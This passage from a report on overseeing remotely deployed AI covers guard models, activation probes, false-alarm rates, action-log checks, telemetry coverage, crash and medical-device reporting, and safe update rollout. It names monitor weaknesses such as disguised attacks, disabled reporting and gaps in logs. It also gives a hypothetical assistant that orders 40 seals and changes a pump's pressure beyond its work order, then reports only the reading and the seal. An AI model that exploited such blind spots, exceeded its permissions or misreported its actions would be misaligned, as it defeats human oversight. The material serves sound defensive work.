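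Compressing a model to fit on a device can reduce its accuracy more on some inputs than on others. One common method, quantization, stores the model's numbers less precisely, and Hao and colleagues note that it can reduce accuracy for particular classes of image. A compressed language model might similarly get worse at Portuguese but not at English. The developer can check for this before release by giving the full and compressed models the same 2,000 questions in each language. If the models agree on 97 percent of the English answers but only 85 percent of the Portuguese ones, experts should read the Portuguese answers that differ.

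Checking more groups brings back false alarms. Twelve languages, ten regions and eight pump types make 960 combinations, so daily checks with a 1 percent false alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms a day. Many of these groups would also have too few requests to test. The developer could check each language and region separately every day, and examine combinations only when one of those checks raises an alarm or there is another reason for concern, such as a new pump sold only in Brazil.

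## Detecting misuse and harmful actions from a distance

Software has to check every request, usually with a guard model, because random samples and privacy-preserving totals can't reliably find one person's misuse among millions of requests.

### Where to run the guard model

The developer can run the guard model on the device, on the deployer's gateway (a server that carries all of a site's requests), or in its own cloud. The memory figures in the table are for guard models with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, stored at four bits per parameter.

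| Place | Memory on the device | Delay | Who has to trust whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 0.3 to 4 GB | About 0.1 seconds for a small classifier, but seconds for a larger model without a graphics processor | The developer trusts the device's owner not to switch it off |
| Deployer's gateway | None | The check itself, plus a trip across the site's network | The developer trusts the deployer to run it and act on alerts |
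| Developer's cloud | None | The check itself, plus a trip over the internet | The deployer trusts the developer with the text |

Memory and speed are the main difficulties on a device. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), current guard models typically have one to nine billion parameters and take seconds per check on an ordinary processor. Much smaller classifiers are faster. Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025), in *LiteLMGuard*, ran one offline on three phones, where it checked a prompt in about 135 milliseconds.

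A server can be faster still. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard that outputs only "allow" or "block", in a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds at up to 50 requests a second. The repair fleet averages 116 requests a second, so it would need at least three such servers, and more at busy times.

A terminal without reception can't reach a server, so its guard model must run on the terminal itself. The guard model must also be able to block requests, because the developer may not receive an alert for a week. Training the assistant to refuse harmful requests isn't enough. Nakka and colleagues tested seven compressed models on phones, and three answered more than 80 percent of plainly harmful requests.

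An air-gapped refinery would do better with a gateway, which can run a large guard model without any text leaving the site. The developer can use remote attestation to check that the gateway is running the approved version, but not to check whether anyone reads the alerts.

### What current guard models can do

Most guard models are separate language models that read the request, the answer or both. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters, including versions that check an answer as the assistant writes it. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) combines fixed rules with several models on roadside computers. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) divides the work between an ordinary processor and a chip designed for neural networks.

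A probe is much cheaper because it reuses calculations that the assistant has already made. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it produces long lists of numbers called activations. If h is the list for one token, a simple probe calculates

risk = σ(w · h + b),

where w and b are learned from labelled examples and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, average the result over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't raise an alarm. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

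A probe has to run wherever the assistant runs, and a developer should expect to train a new one for each model. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) introduces probes for 29 open models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

The table gives each paper's own results. A perfect F1 score is 1.

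| Source | Type of guard | Delay or cost | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Separate models, 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | Depends on size and hardware | F1 of 0.88 to 0.90 on English prompts | Depends heavily on the requests |
| Nakka and colleagues | Small classifier on a phone | About 135 ms | 97 to 98% | 2 to 3% |
| *An Inline Control Architecture* | Rules and several models on roadside computers | Within 118 ms for 95% of checks | 98.0% | 2.7% |
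| *COGNIT-Guard* | Classifier using two kinds of chip | Designed for a fixed delay limit | 98.4% | 0.42% |
| *SingProbe Technical Report* | Probe | Less than 0.5% extra | F1 of about 0.87 | 0.01% of answers to mostly simple, harmless questions |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Probe, then a separate model | 3.5% of the previous system's computing | Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts | At most 0.05% of real traffic |
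| Kramár and colleagues | Probe | Over 10,000 times cheaper than a large model | 91% of short attacks, 58% of deliberately disguised ones | 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, 6.7% of harmless security questions |

These results are hard to compare because false alarm rates depend heavily on what people ask. *PGuard* (2026) reports that the largest Qwen3Guard model flagged 0.43 percent of queries in Alpaca, a set of written instructions, but 13 percent in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Some of the WildChat queries may have been harmful, but probably too few to explain a thirtyfold difference. SingProbe's very low rate was measured on harmless questions that include school mathematics, which few guards would mistake for an attack. The repair company needs to test its guard on harmless requests that resemble misuse, such as an engineer asking how to test a safety interlock.

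Measuring a low false-alarm rate also requires a large test. COGNIT-Guard's rate of 0.42 percent comes from one false alarm in 238 harmless requests, so the true rate could be 2 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent, a developer would need about 3,000 harmless requests without a single false alarm.

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained two guards on the same data: one wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and a lighter one gave only the verdict. The reasoning didn't improve accuracy, and the lighter guard detected far more harmful text when both had to keep false alarms very low. That is a good reason to choose the lighter design for a small terminal.

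### Ninety-five harmful requests in ten thousand alerts

Even a good guard produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. If one in 100,000 of the repair fleet's ten million daily requests is harmful, a guard that detects 95 percent of these with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent will flag about 95 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones each day.

| | Requests | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
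| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | about 10,100 |

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. If each reviewer read 480 alerts a day, it would take 21 people working full time to find 95 harmful requests. At the roadside guard's false-alarm rate of 2.7 percent, there would be 270,000 false alarms a day.

Improving detection barely helps, because a guard that caught every harmful request would find only five more. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but for half the alerts to be real, the guard must wrongly flag no more than about one harmless request in 105,000. To confirm a rate that low, the developer would need to run over 300,000 harmless test requests without a false alarm.

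Developers therefore usually add a slower, more accurate check. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on real traffic, a probe checked all requests and passed about 5.5 percent to a separate model, and the two together flagged 0.05 percent. At the same rates, the repair fleet would send 550,000 requests a day to the separate model and produce 5,000 alerts. Kramár and colleagues found that combining a probe with a larger model that checked about 8 percent of cases produced fewer errors than using either alone, although their margins of error were wide.

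The benefit is easy to overestimate. The larger model in that study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged only 0.3 percent of ordinary coding requests but 14 percent of harmless security questions. The repair fleet's 10,000 false alarms are not ordinary requests, because one guard has already wrongly flagged them. At the 14 percent rate, about 1,400 of them would remain, alongside about 87 of the 95 harmful requests, and only one alert in 17 would be real. At the 0.3 percent rate, only 30 false alarms would remain.

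It helps to combine guards that make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining a probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's and classifier's scores also agreed less closely than the two classifiers' scores did.

### Reviewing alerts without reading the text

After the automatic checks, a person would normally read the remaining requests. If only a verdict may leave the customer's site, the developer can't see why the guard was wrong, which it needs to know to improve the guard. Improving it is even harder if the developer can't see the risk scores, as with Claude Gov.

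The developer can still count alerts. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, a terminal that handles 200 harmless requests a day should produce one alert every five days on average, so ten in a day would be striking. The reason may be innocent, so the developer could ask the customer what job the technician had that day, which reveals much less than the requests would.

Counting flags wouldn't catch the contractor who asked forty questions, because a guard that reads each question separately might flag none of them. The plant's gateway is probably the best place to check them together, because it can link the questions to his login without sending them to the developer.

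### When the assistant can act

Checking words works even less well when the assistant is an agent that uses tools. In most of the cyber operations described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), AI carried out or coordinated the attack, often through several agents, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Any one message in such an operation may show little, but the commands and their results can show that someone is breaking into a network.

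The developer or deployer can compare an agent's logged actions, permissions and results with its assigned task. For example, they could compare a repair assistant's logs with a work order for reading the pressure in pump 3 and ordering one seal.

| Action | Permission | Result | Does it fit the work order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read pump 3's pressure | Allowed | 4 bar | Yes |
| Order 40 seals | Allowed | Supplier accepts the order | No, the order was for one |
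| Set pump 3 to 9 bar | Allowed | Pressure changes | No |
| Open pump 7's controls | Refused | Nothing changes | No |

If the assistant then told the technician "The pressure is 4 bar and I have ordered the seal", a guard model that read only the conversation would flag nothing. Permissions wouldn't be enough either, since they stopped only the attempt to open pump 7's controls. The log should keep that attempt because repeated blocked attempts could mean the assistant is malfunctioning or someone is manipulating it.

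Much of the comparison doesn't require a language model. The developer can write one rule that forbids an assistant with a reading task from changing any setting, and another that limits an order to the quantity requested. A guard model can then check any actions the rules don't cover against the work order.

The task description should come from the deployer's work-order system, because a confused or manipulated assistant might describe its own task wrongly. The log should also record any changes the technician makes to the task, or the check will raise a false alarm when they ask for a second seal.

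Some harmful actions look reasonable on their own. The assistant might raise a pump's alarm limit during one job on Monday and the pump's pressure during another on Thursday. To detect the danger, the software has to group actions by pump as well as by job.

Agents also produce more to check. If each request led to five actions, the fleet would take 50 million actions a day, and a rule that wrongly flagged one action in 10,000 would produce 5,000 false alarms a day. It is better to check the most dangerous actions before the assistant takes them. A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters before a pressure change, and an offline terminal can prompt the technician to confirm the change.

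Customers may share these logs more willingly than full conversations, because the developer can learn a good deal about the assistant but very little about the plant from an entry such as "Reading task, attempted to change a setting, blocked".

### Resellers and countries a developer doesn't serve

A developer can also be unable to tell who is using its own servers, if they get access through someone else. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. It says the companies wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique known as distillation.

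The companies bought access through proxy services, which resell it by forwarding customers' requests from their own accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a grey market with discounts of 70 to 90 percent on subscription prices.

Anthropic's September 2026 report shows how differently such traffic can be spread across accounts. It attributes to Alibaba a peak of nearly three million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. That is up to about 850 per account, over four times what a repair terminal handles. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day per account if it used them all evenly. A daily request limit might have caught Alibaba's accounts but would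 have missed Moonshot's.

Anthropic therefore looks for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and related network addresses. This doesn't require reading every conversation, but it does require access to account data. The proxy networks also use other companies' cloud platforms, where a developer would need the platform's help to connect the accounts.

The apparent location of an account is weak evidence of where its user is. Most of the accounts Moonshot used seemed to be in Singapore and Japan. When Anthropic suspects resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require proof of identity and ban anyone who doesn't provide it. But when it banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to other accounts. Identity checks also work poorly against stolen credentials, because the account belongs to a real customer.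 In one case, criminals used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Anthropic's figures come from its own investigations. It competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so outside confirmation would be valuable. It says unnamed industry partners corroborated some of the February findings.

An intermediary can conceal the purpose of a request as well as its source. Anthropic found a group of dating apps in which Claude played invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation showed that the operators were deceiving users for money.

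Sometimes the missing information comes from another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), at least one email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing emails. Occasionally users reveal such information themselves. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of accounts whose users asked ChatGPT to polish work reports about running their operation.

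OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people may use different companies' models for different parts of an operation. Each developer might then see only a harmless part, which makes sharing leads especially important.

### Outside signs of open-weight model use

A developer that publishes its model's weights has no user accounts to link when looking for misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests watching for abuse of similar models that companies host, examining modified versions of the model that people publish, and sharing warnings between organisations.

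Download counts are the easiest sign of use to collect, but they are hard to interpret. A company could download the repair assistant once and copy it to 50,000 terminals, while a test server that fetched a new copy every night would add 365 downloads a year. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used internal records from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, because its public counts are less precise. *The ATOM Report* (2026) removed unusual spikes from download counts and added data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The OpenRouter data are better evidence of use, but they exclude anyone who runs a model privately.

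*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that companies hosting models could publish regular reports on downloads, queries or users. Such figures would help a developer judge which of its models matter most, but not how many people misuse them.

Text or images found online can help reveal which model produced them, particularly if they contain a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the model. Developers can also build a fingerprint into the model that helps them recognise modified versions. Both are harder to preserve once other people control the weights. Even a clear match shows only that someone used the model, not who they were or what else they did with it.

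Public incidents and voluntary reports can provide that detail, but only if someone notices the harm, connects it to the model and reports it. A hospital that finds a dangerous error might contact the developer, but a criminal misusing the model has reason not to. A year without reports could mean that nobody misused the model or that nobody traced the harm back to it, and the developer couldn't tell which.

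## Estimating how much goes unseen

A lack of reported incidents may mean that the deployed systems are safe or that the monitoring isn't working. To tell which, a developer has to estimate how many problems its monitoring would miss, using three measures. Coverage is the share of deployed systems, or of their operation, that sends usable reports. Sensitivity is the share of real events on covered systems that the monitoring detects. Detection delay is the time between an event and the developer learning of it.

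Monitoring coverage is easy to overstate. If a developer has 50,000 repair terminals in use and 45,000 of them sent at least one heartbeat last month, it could claim 90 percent coverage. But if a fault had destroyed half of each terminal's log entries, the developer would have usable records of only about 45 percent of requests. Calculating coverage also requires knowing how many systems are in use. The publisher of an open-weight model doesn't know this, so it can't calculate coverage.

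Sensitivity falls with every step that can fail. If triggers fire on 70 percent of events and reviewers recognise 70 percent of what the triggers save, the developer detects 49 percent of events. Sensitivity also differs between kinds of event, so a guard model that catches nearly every question about explosives may miss every wrong torque value.

The average reporting delay looks too short when the developer counts only the reports it has received. Suppose ten terminals have the same fault. Eight report it within two days, and the other two are still out of contact in a valley after 60 days. The average delay of the reports received is under two days. It would be more honest to say that the developer knew of 80 percent of the faults within a week, although it can calculate that figure only after it finds the other two.

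### What silence can mean

A terminal that reports no problems may have none, or it may be off, out of reach or no longer reporting because someone has disabled the software. Heartbeats and the security chip's count of log entries help distinguish these cases.

| Reason for silence | Heartbeats | What the developer finds later |
|---|---|---|
| All is well | Continue | The counter has risen normally, and the log contains no problems |
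| The terminal is off | Stop | The counter has barely moved |
| The link is down | Stop | A backlog arrives, and the number of entries matches the counter |
| Someone has disabled reporting | Stop, or continue if only the guard model is off | The site kept ordering parts through the assistant, but entries or risk scores are missing |

The developer can't use the last column for a terminal until it reconnects or somebody visits it. Until then, the developer should count a terminal that isn't reporting as unknown rather than healthy.

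### An event that happens once per million device-days

Suppose the assistant changes a pump's pressure without permission about once per million device-days. The fleet accumulates 50,000 device-days every day, so this happens about once every 20 days. The chance that the developer sees at least one case is

P = 1 − e^(−N × t × r × c × s),

where N is the number of terminals, t the number of days, r the rate per device-day, c the coverage and s the sensitivity. For a 95 percent chance, the product N × t × r × c × s has to be about 3.

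| Coverage | Sensitivity | Days for a 95% chance of seeing one case | Highest likely rate after 60 days without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 60 | 1 per million device-days |
| 100% | 50% | 120 | 2 per million |
| 40% | 100% | 150 | 2.5 per million |
| 40% | 50% | 300 | 5 per million |

With 40 percent coverage and 50 percent sensitivity, about 15 pumps will have had their pressure changed by day 300. The developer also has to add the detection delay, so it will wait 307 days if reports take a week to arrive.

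The last column comes from the rule of three. If a developer sees no events in n trials, it can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n. Here n should include only the device-days on which the developer would have noticed an event. The fleet accumulates three million device-days in sixty days, but at 40 percent coverage and 50 percent sensitivity only 600,000 of them count.

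The rule assumes a constant rate, but a software update can change the rate. The developer should therefore restart the count with each version. If it updates the assistant every 30 days, then even with perfect monitoring it can't show that the rate is below two per million before the next update. With 40 percent coverage and 50 percent sensitivity, it can't show that the rate is below ten per million.

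### When the silent terminals are the riskier ones

The calculation also assumes that silent terminals behave like the ones that report, which is often too optimistic. Terminals in remote places may serve older pumps, and a customer that has disabled reporting may have something to hide. An accident can also break the connection needed to report it.

Suppose 20,000 terminals report and have 0.5 events per million device-days, while the 30,000 silent ones have five per million. Over 300 days, about three events happen on the reporting terminals and 45 on the silent ones. If monitoring detects half of the events on reporting terminals, the developer has a 22 percent chance of seeing none of the 48. It might then apply the rule of three to the whole fleet and conclude that there were probably no more than 15 events.

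To correct the limit, the developer can multiply it by c + (1 − c) × k, where c is the fraction of terminals that report and k is how many times riskier the silent terminals are. With 40 percent coverage and k = 10, the limit rises from 1 per million to 6.4 per million. The developer can't learn k from the reports that arrive, so it has to investigate some silent terminals or choose a cautious value.

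### What American crash reports show

If developers know less about systems they have less control over, crash reports should show it. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes in which driving automation was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. The rule covers self-driving cars, such as robotaxis, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a driver stays attentive. Level 2 systems are mostly in privately owned cars.

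NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, with data up to 15 May 2026, warns against treating the reports as representative of all crashes. A manufacturer with advanced telemetry may report more crashes simply because it learns of more, while one without it may never learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch.

The annual figures fit this warning but don't prove it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that companies will file 2,810 urgent reports a year about self-driving cars and 3,704 about Level 2 systems, under nearly identical criteria. Millions of cars have Level 2 systems and far fewer drive themselves, so many Level 2 crashes may be going unreported. But robotaxis spend all day in city traffic with the automation on, so they would have more crashes per car anyway. NHTSA doesn't require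 companies to report mileage, so there is no way to separate the two explanations using these reports.

A March 2026 report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, made a more informative comparison, between Level 2 manufacturers, which all sell mainly to private owners. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 percent of the total. No other carmaker reported more than 99, and Ford reported 35. Tesla named telemetry as its source for 83 percent of its reports. Ford named it for two, one from its own test of an experimental system and one that a driver seems to have reported. Tesla's system may also perform differently, but the NTSB thought the gap in reported incidents was too large for that to be the only cause.

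Ford learned of two fatal crashes involving its hands-free BlueCruise system from outside sources. On 24 February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary car in San Antonio, and one person died. Ford found out nearly two weeks later from an online forum. On 3 March, another Ford using BlueCruise killed two people in Philadelphia. Ford learned of that crash a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

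The San Antonio car had been sending data about the driver's attention, with the last sample taken six seconds before the crash. But Ford's telemetry didn't include whether the airbags had gone off, because Ford built it to evaluate the system rather than to detect crashes. In Philadelphia, the car's automatic emergency call included airbag data but not whether BlueCruise was on.

The evidence indicates that manufacturers know less about cars when private owners operate them, but how much less depends heavily on what the telemetry was designed to detect. It doesn't support the broader claim that awareness declines with distance, because Ford's cars were no further from their maker than Tesla's.

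NHTSA found that even Tesla's telemetry had missed some crashes with Autopilot on. The agency's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that Tesla receives crash data only if the car has mobile reception and the antenna survives. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. The bias described earlier occurs here, since a car can't report a crash violent enough to destroy its antenna.

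A company that receives telemetry quickly may still be slow to report to others. *Feds Probe Tesla For Alleged Delay In Reporting Autopilot Crashes* (Hogan, 2025) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2025 into late reports from Tesla. The company said any delay was unintentional.

Under the reporting rule, a carmaker must report a crash only once it has notice of it, so Consumer Reports (2026) warned that a company could avoid reporting by not collecting the data. The group wanted the duty to cover any manufacturer with the technical ability to know about a crash. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, pointing out that notice can come from any source, including news reports and lawsuits. The NTSB recommended requiring new Level 2 cars to notify their makers of reportable crashes automatically.

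An AI developer could create the same incentive by ranking customers on how few incidents they report. The customer that reports the fewest might have the safest assistant, or it might be the worst at reporting incidents.

Language models are probably harder to monitor than the comparison with crash reports suggests. A serious crash triggers airbags and brings police, doctors and insurers, and the police led investigators to Ford after the Philadelphia crash. An assistant that recommends the wrong torque doesn't prompt a similar response. The comparison works better for an assistant's actions than for its advice, because a pressure change, like an airbag deployment, is a definite event that software can record and report.

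### What medical-device reports show

Medical AI is more like the repair assistant, since a wrong result can look normal and do harm much later. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked a set of 823 AI devices to 943 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received between 2010 and 2023. Two product types, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood glucose, accounted for 594 of the reports. The paper's table attributes only 82 percent of the reports to the top four product types, which conflicts with its claim that fewer than five devices produced over 98 percent.

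Those two products aren't necessarily the worst. Babic and colleagues point out that the products' makers may just be more diligent about reporting, and nobody knows how often people used each device.

The reports also lack details needed to judge the monitoring. None gave the location of the event, so an analyst can't tell which hospitals never report. The date was missing from 32 percent, compared with 22 percent for medical devices generally, and nobody can calculate the detection delay without it. Reporters can choose malfunction, injury or death, but none of these categories describes a model that works well overall but badly for one group of patients.

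*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) checked 903 devices against the FDA's database and safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, and 22 of these appeared in neither source. The manufacturers may have found those faults through their own testing, and a search by product name can miss reports. Still, a developer relying on these sources would have had no warning of about half the recalls.

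The overlap between the sources allows a rough estimate of how many devices both missed. The FDA's database contained reports on 52 devices and the European notices covered 41, with 16 in both. The database therefore included 16 of the 41 devices in the notices, or 39 percent. If it included the same share of all devices with problems, there would be about 52 / 0.39 = 133 of them, compared with the 77 that appeared in at least one source.

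This method, called capture-recapture, assumes that appearing in one source doesn't affect the chance of appearing in the other. Some devices are sold only in America or only in Europe, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. Serious faults tend to reach both sources, which makes the estimate too low. The figure of 133 is therefore a reason to suspect a large gap, but it doesn't reliably measure the gap's size.

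Comparisons between countries are even harder. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes searching several regulators' databases, each of which needed its own search method. Detail varied between countries and even between reports, and standard device names include no codes for AI. *From model failure to system harm* concludes that such reports show AI systems can be involved in harm but give no reliable estimate of how often.

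These studies can show gaps in reporting, but not how many patients received a wrong result. They also apply only partly to language models. About three-quarters of the devices in the study by Ren and colleagues were for radiology, where a device does a fairly narrow job and a specialist can often check the result. A language assistant answers questions on almost anything, so its mistakes are harder to recognise and categorise, and a larger share of them probably goes unreported.

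### Checking the monitoring itself

A developer can estimate its monitoring's coverage and sensitivity by creating events whose details it already knows and counting how many the monitoring reports. For example, it could put a test in an ordinary update that makes 200 randomly chosen terminals each run a scripted conversation on a random date. In the script, the assistant changes the pressure of a simulated pump without permission. The test is stored on the terminal, so it runs even where there is no reception.

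If coverage is 40 percent and sensitivity is 50 percent, about 40 of the 200 reports should arrive. If only ten arrive, the developer is seeing 5 percent of events rather than 20 percent, and its 300-day wait becomes 1,200 days. Late arrivals would show that the detection delay is longer than the developer thought. The developer should agree on the tests with customers in advance but withhold the dates, because staff who recognise a test may respond unusually well. Sensitivity to real events is also likely to be lower than in the tests, because planted events resemble problems that somebody has already imagined.

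Surprise audits show why terminals are silent. The developer, or a local inspector it trusts, could visit 300 of the 30,000 silent terminals, chosen at random. If monitoring is working, most will be in cupboards or places without reception. But the inspector may find terminals that technicians use every day with reporting switched off, which would mean monitoring is failing. Finding 60 of these would suggest that the fleet has about 6,000, give or take 1,400. The customer's contract has to allow visits at short notice, or staff could switch reporting back on first.

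Audits can't measure very rare events. If each terminal holds 64 days of entries, 300 visits would cover only 19,200 device-days, and finding no events would set an upper limit of about 156 per million device-days. Lowering that limit to one per million would require reading the entries on nearly 47,000 terminals, which is more than the number of silent ones. Inspectors can more usefully look for common warning signs, such as disabled guard models and blocked attempts to change settings.

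Comparing local logs with received reports can locate a failure. For example, an engineer at the customer's site might search the logs of 200 terminals for every pressure change and release only the entry numbers and times. If the logs contain 50 changes and the developer received reports of 30, 40 percent never reached the developer. Losses spread across all the terminals suggest a badly written trigger, while losses from a few suggest a bad connection or changed settings.

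Local logs can also have gaps. The BlueCruise module in the San Antonio car didn't record the crash. Ford suggested that the car had lost power, but the NTSB noted that its hazard lights were flashing afterwards and couldn't determine why the recording was missing. The engineer should therefore check some of the terminals' logs against those of the pump controllers.

Complaints are another independent source of evidence. NHTSA checks carmakers' reports against police reports, news stories and complaints from drivers, and a developer can similarly check its telemetry against support calls and customers' repair records. If monitoring were failing, customers would describe incidents missing from the telemetry.

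Suppose the developer found 40 faults through telemetry and 30 through complaints, with 12 in both. Telemetry caught 12 of the 30 faults that customers complained about, or 40 percent, so the total is perhaps 40 / 0.4 = 100. The developer knows of 58, which leaves about 42 that neither source has found. If well-connected sites also complain more, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The developer should also make a separate estimate for each kind of problem, because complaints reveal unnecessary refusals much better than dangerous help.

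## Correcting, restricting or stopping a remote system

A developer that finds a fault in a remote system has to decide how strongly to respond. Stronger responses usually need more access and cause more trouble for people who rely on the system. The table lists six responses for the repair assistant, from mildest to strongest.

| Response | Access the developer needs | Effect on the technician |
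|---|---|---|
| Warn the deployer | A phone number | None until the deployer acts, so the technician may keep trusting wrong answers |
| Change a filter or threshold | A way to deliver a small settings file | A stricter setting refuses more ordinary requests |
| Disable one function | A switch in the software and a way to deliver the command | The technician orders parts or adjusts the pump by hand |
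| Return to an earlier model | An old copy on the terminal and a way to deliver the command | Later improvements disappear, and old faults return |
| Replace the model | A connection or disk that can carry several gigabytes | Answers the technician had learned to trust may change |
| Stop the system | A command the terminal obeys, or a permission the developer can decline to renew | The technician works from paper manuals |

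The developer should generally choose the mildest response that removes the danger, but a slow connection may rule some out. At 50 kB a second, a model compressed to 4 GB takes over 22 hours to download, while a 10 kB settings file takes a fifth of a second. If the assistant recommends the wrong torque for one type of bolt, the developer can immediately send a setting that makes it refer technicians to the manual for that bolt, then send the corrected model weeks later.

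Rolling back to an earlier model helps only if a recent update caused the fault. If the manufacturer has changed the correct torque, the earlier model will also give the old figure.

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe a similar range of responses for models that developers serve themselves, as well as limits on particular users and on how often people can use a model. In one of their scenarios, a company lowers the hourly usage limit for everyone except customers it has approved, such as emergency services. They warn that a full shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. A company may take much longer to withdraw a model that hospitals use, so it should agree on possible restrictions and fallbacks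 with its customers in advance.

### Sending an update safely

A bad correction can do more harm than the original fault. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a configuration update to gather telemetry on possible new attack techniques (CrowdStrike, *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)*, 2024). The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the update had crashed more than eight million devices (Computer Weekly, *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*). Ten days later, about 99 percent of the company's Windows sensors were online again (CrowdStrike, *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, 2024).

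For the repair fleet, a safer update would have five steps:

1. The developer signs the update, and terminals reject any update without a valid signature. A signed update can still be faulty.
2. The developer sends it to a trial group of 500 terminals, which should include every camera type and some places with poor reception.
3. If the trial goes well, the developer extends the release to 10 percent of the fleet, then half, then all of it. It pauses between stages and halts the release if crashes or refusals increase.
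4. Each terminal stores the new version beside the old one, restarts and answers twenty questions with known answers. If the new version fails the test or keeps crashing, the start-up program loads the old one.
5. The terminal reports which version it is running. Until that report arrives, the developer counts the terminal as not updated.

A trial reveals crashes much more easily than wrong answers. If an update crashes one terminal in 100, a trial group of 500 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one crash. But if the update makes one answer in 500 wrong, the usual sample of one request in 1,000 will include a wrong answer from the trial group only about once every five days. The developer should sample the trial group more heavily, perhaps one request in 200, so that a reviewer has about one wrong answer a day to find.

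The automatic return has to work without a connection, because a faulty update may break the connection. Attackers could also use the automatic return to force a terminal back to a version with a known security flaw. The security chip can prevent this by storing the lowest version number the terminal may run. The developer should raise that number only after the new version has proved reliable, or the terminal will have no version to return to.

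Pausing between stages of a rollout leaves the fault in place for longer. If the developer waits two days after the trial and two more after updating 10 percent of terminals, the other 45,000 terminals answer 36 million requests with the faulty model in those four days. If the fault is dangerous, the developer can disable the affected function first and then test the new model properly.

CrowdStrike's failure showed that even a settings file needs a short trial. If the update had gone first to 1 percent of the affected machines and someone had noticed the crashes, roughly 80,000 would have failed instead of eight million. CrowdStrike (2024) says it has since added deployment layers and acceptance checks. The trade magazine Intelligent Tech Channels also lists staggered releases and rollback tests among CrowdStrike's planned changes.

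### How long an old version stays in use

Suppose 70 percent of the terminals connect daily, 20 percent weekly and 10 percent every 30 days, with contact times spread evenly. If the developer releases an update to all of them at once, the share still waiting after t days is

0.7 × max(0, 1 − t) + 0.2 × max(0, 1 − t/7) + 0.1 × max(0, 1 − t/30).

| Time since release | Share without the update | Terminals |
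|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63% | 31,700 |
| 1 day | 27% | 13,400 |
| 7 days | 8% | 3,800 |
| 14 days | 5% | 2,700 |
| 30 days | 0% | 0 |

The average wait is about two and a half days. The terminals that connect every 30 days are a tenth of the fleet but account for nearly 60 percent of the total wait. Having them connect every 15 days would cut the fleet's average wait by 0.75 days, more than twice the gain from having the daily group connect every hour.

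These figures are too optimistic if a connection is too short for the download. A terminal that connects for ten minutes a day at 50 kB a second can download 30 MB a day, so a 4 GB model would take 133 days. The developer could send only the parts of the model that have changed, or ask technicians to connect the terminal in a workshop with faster internet.

Confirming an update can take even longer. If a terminal downloads the update during its monthly contact but installs it afterwards, the developer won't know whether the installation worked until the next month's contact.

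### Permissions that expire

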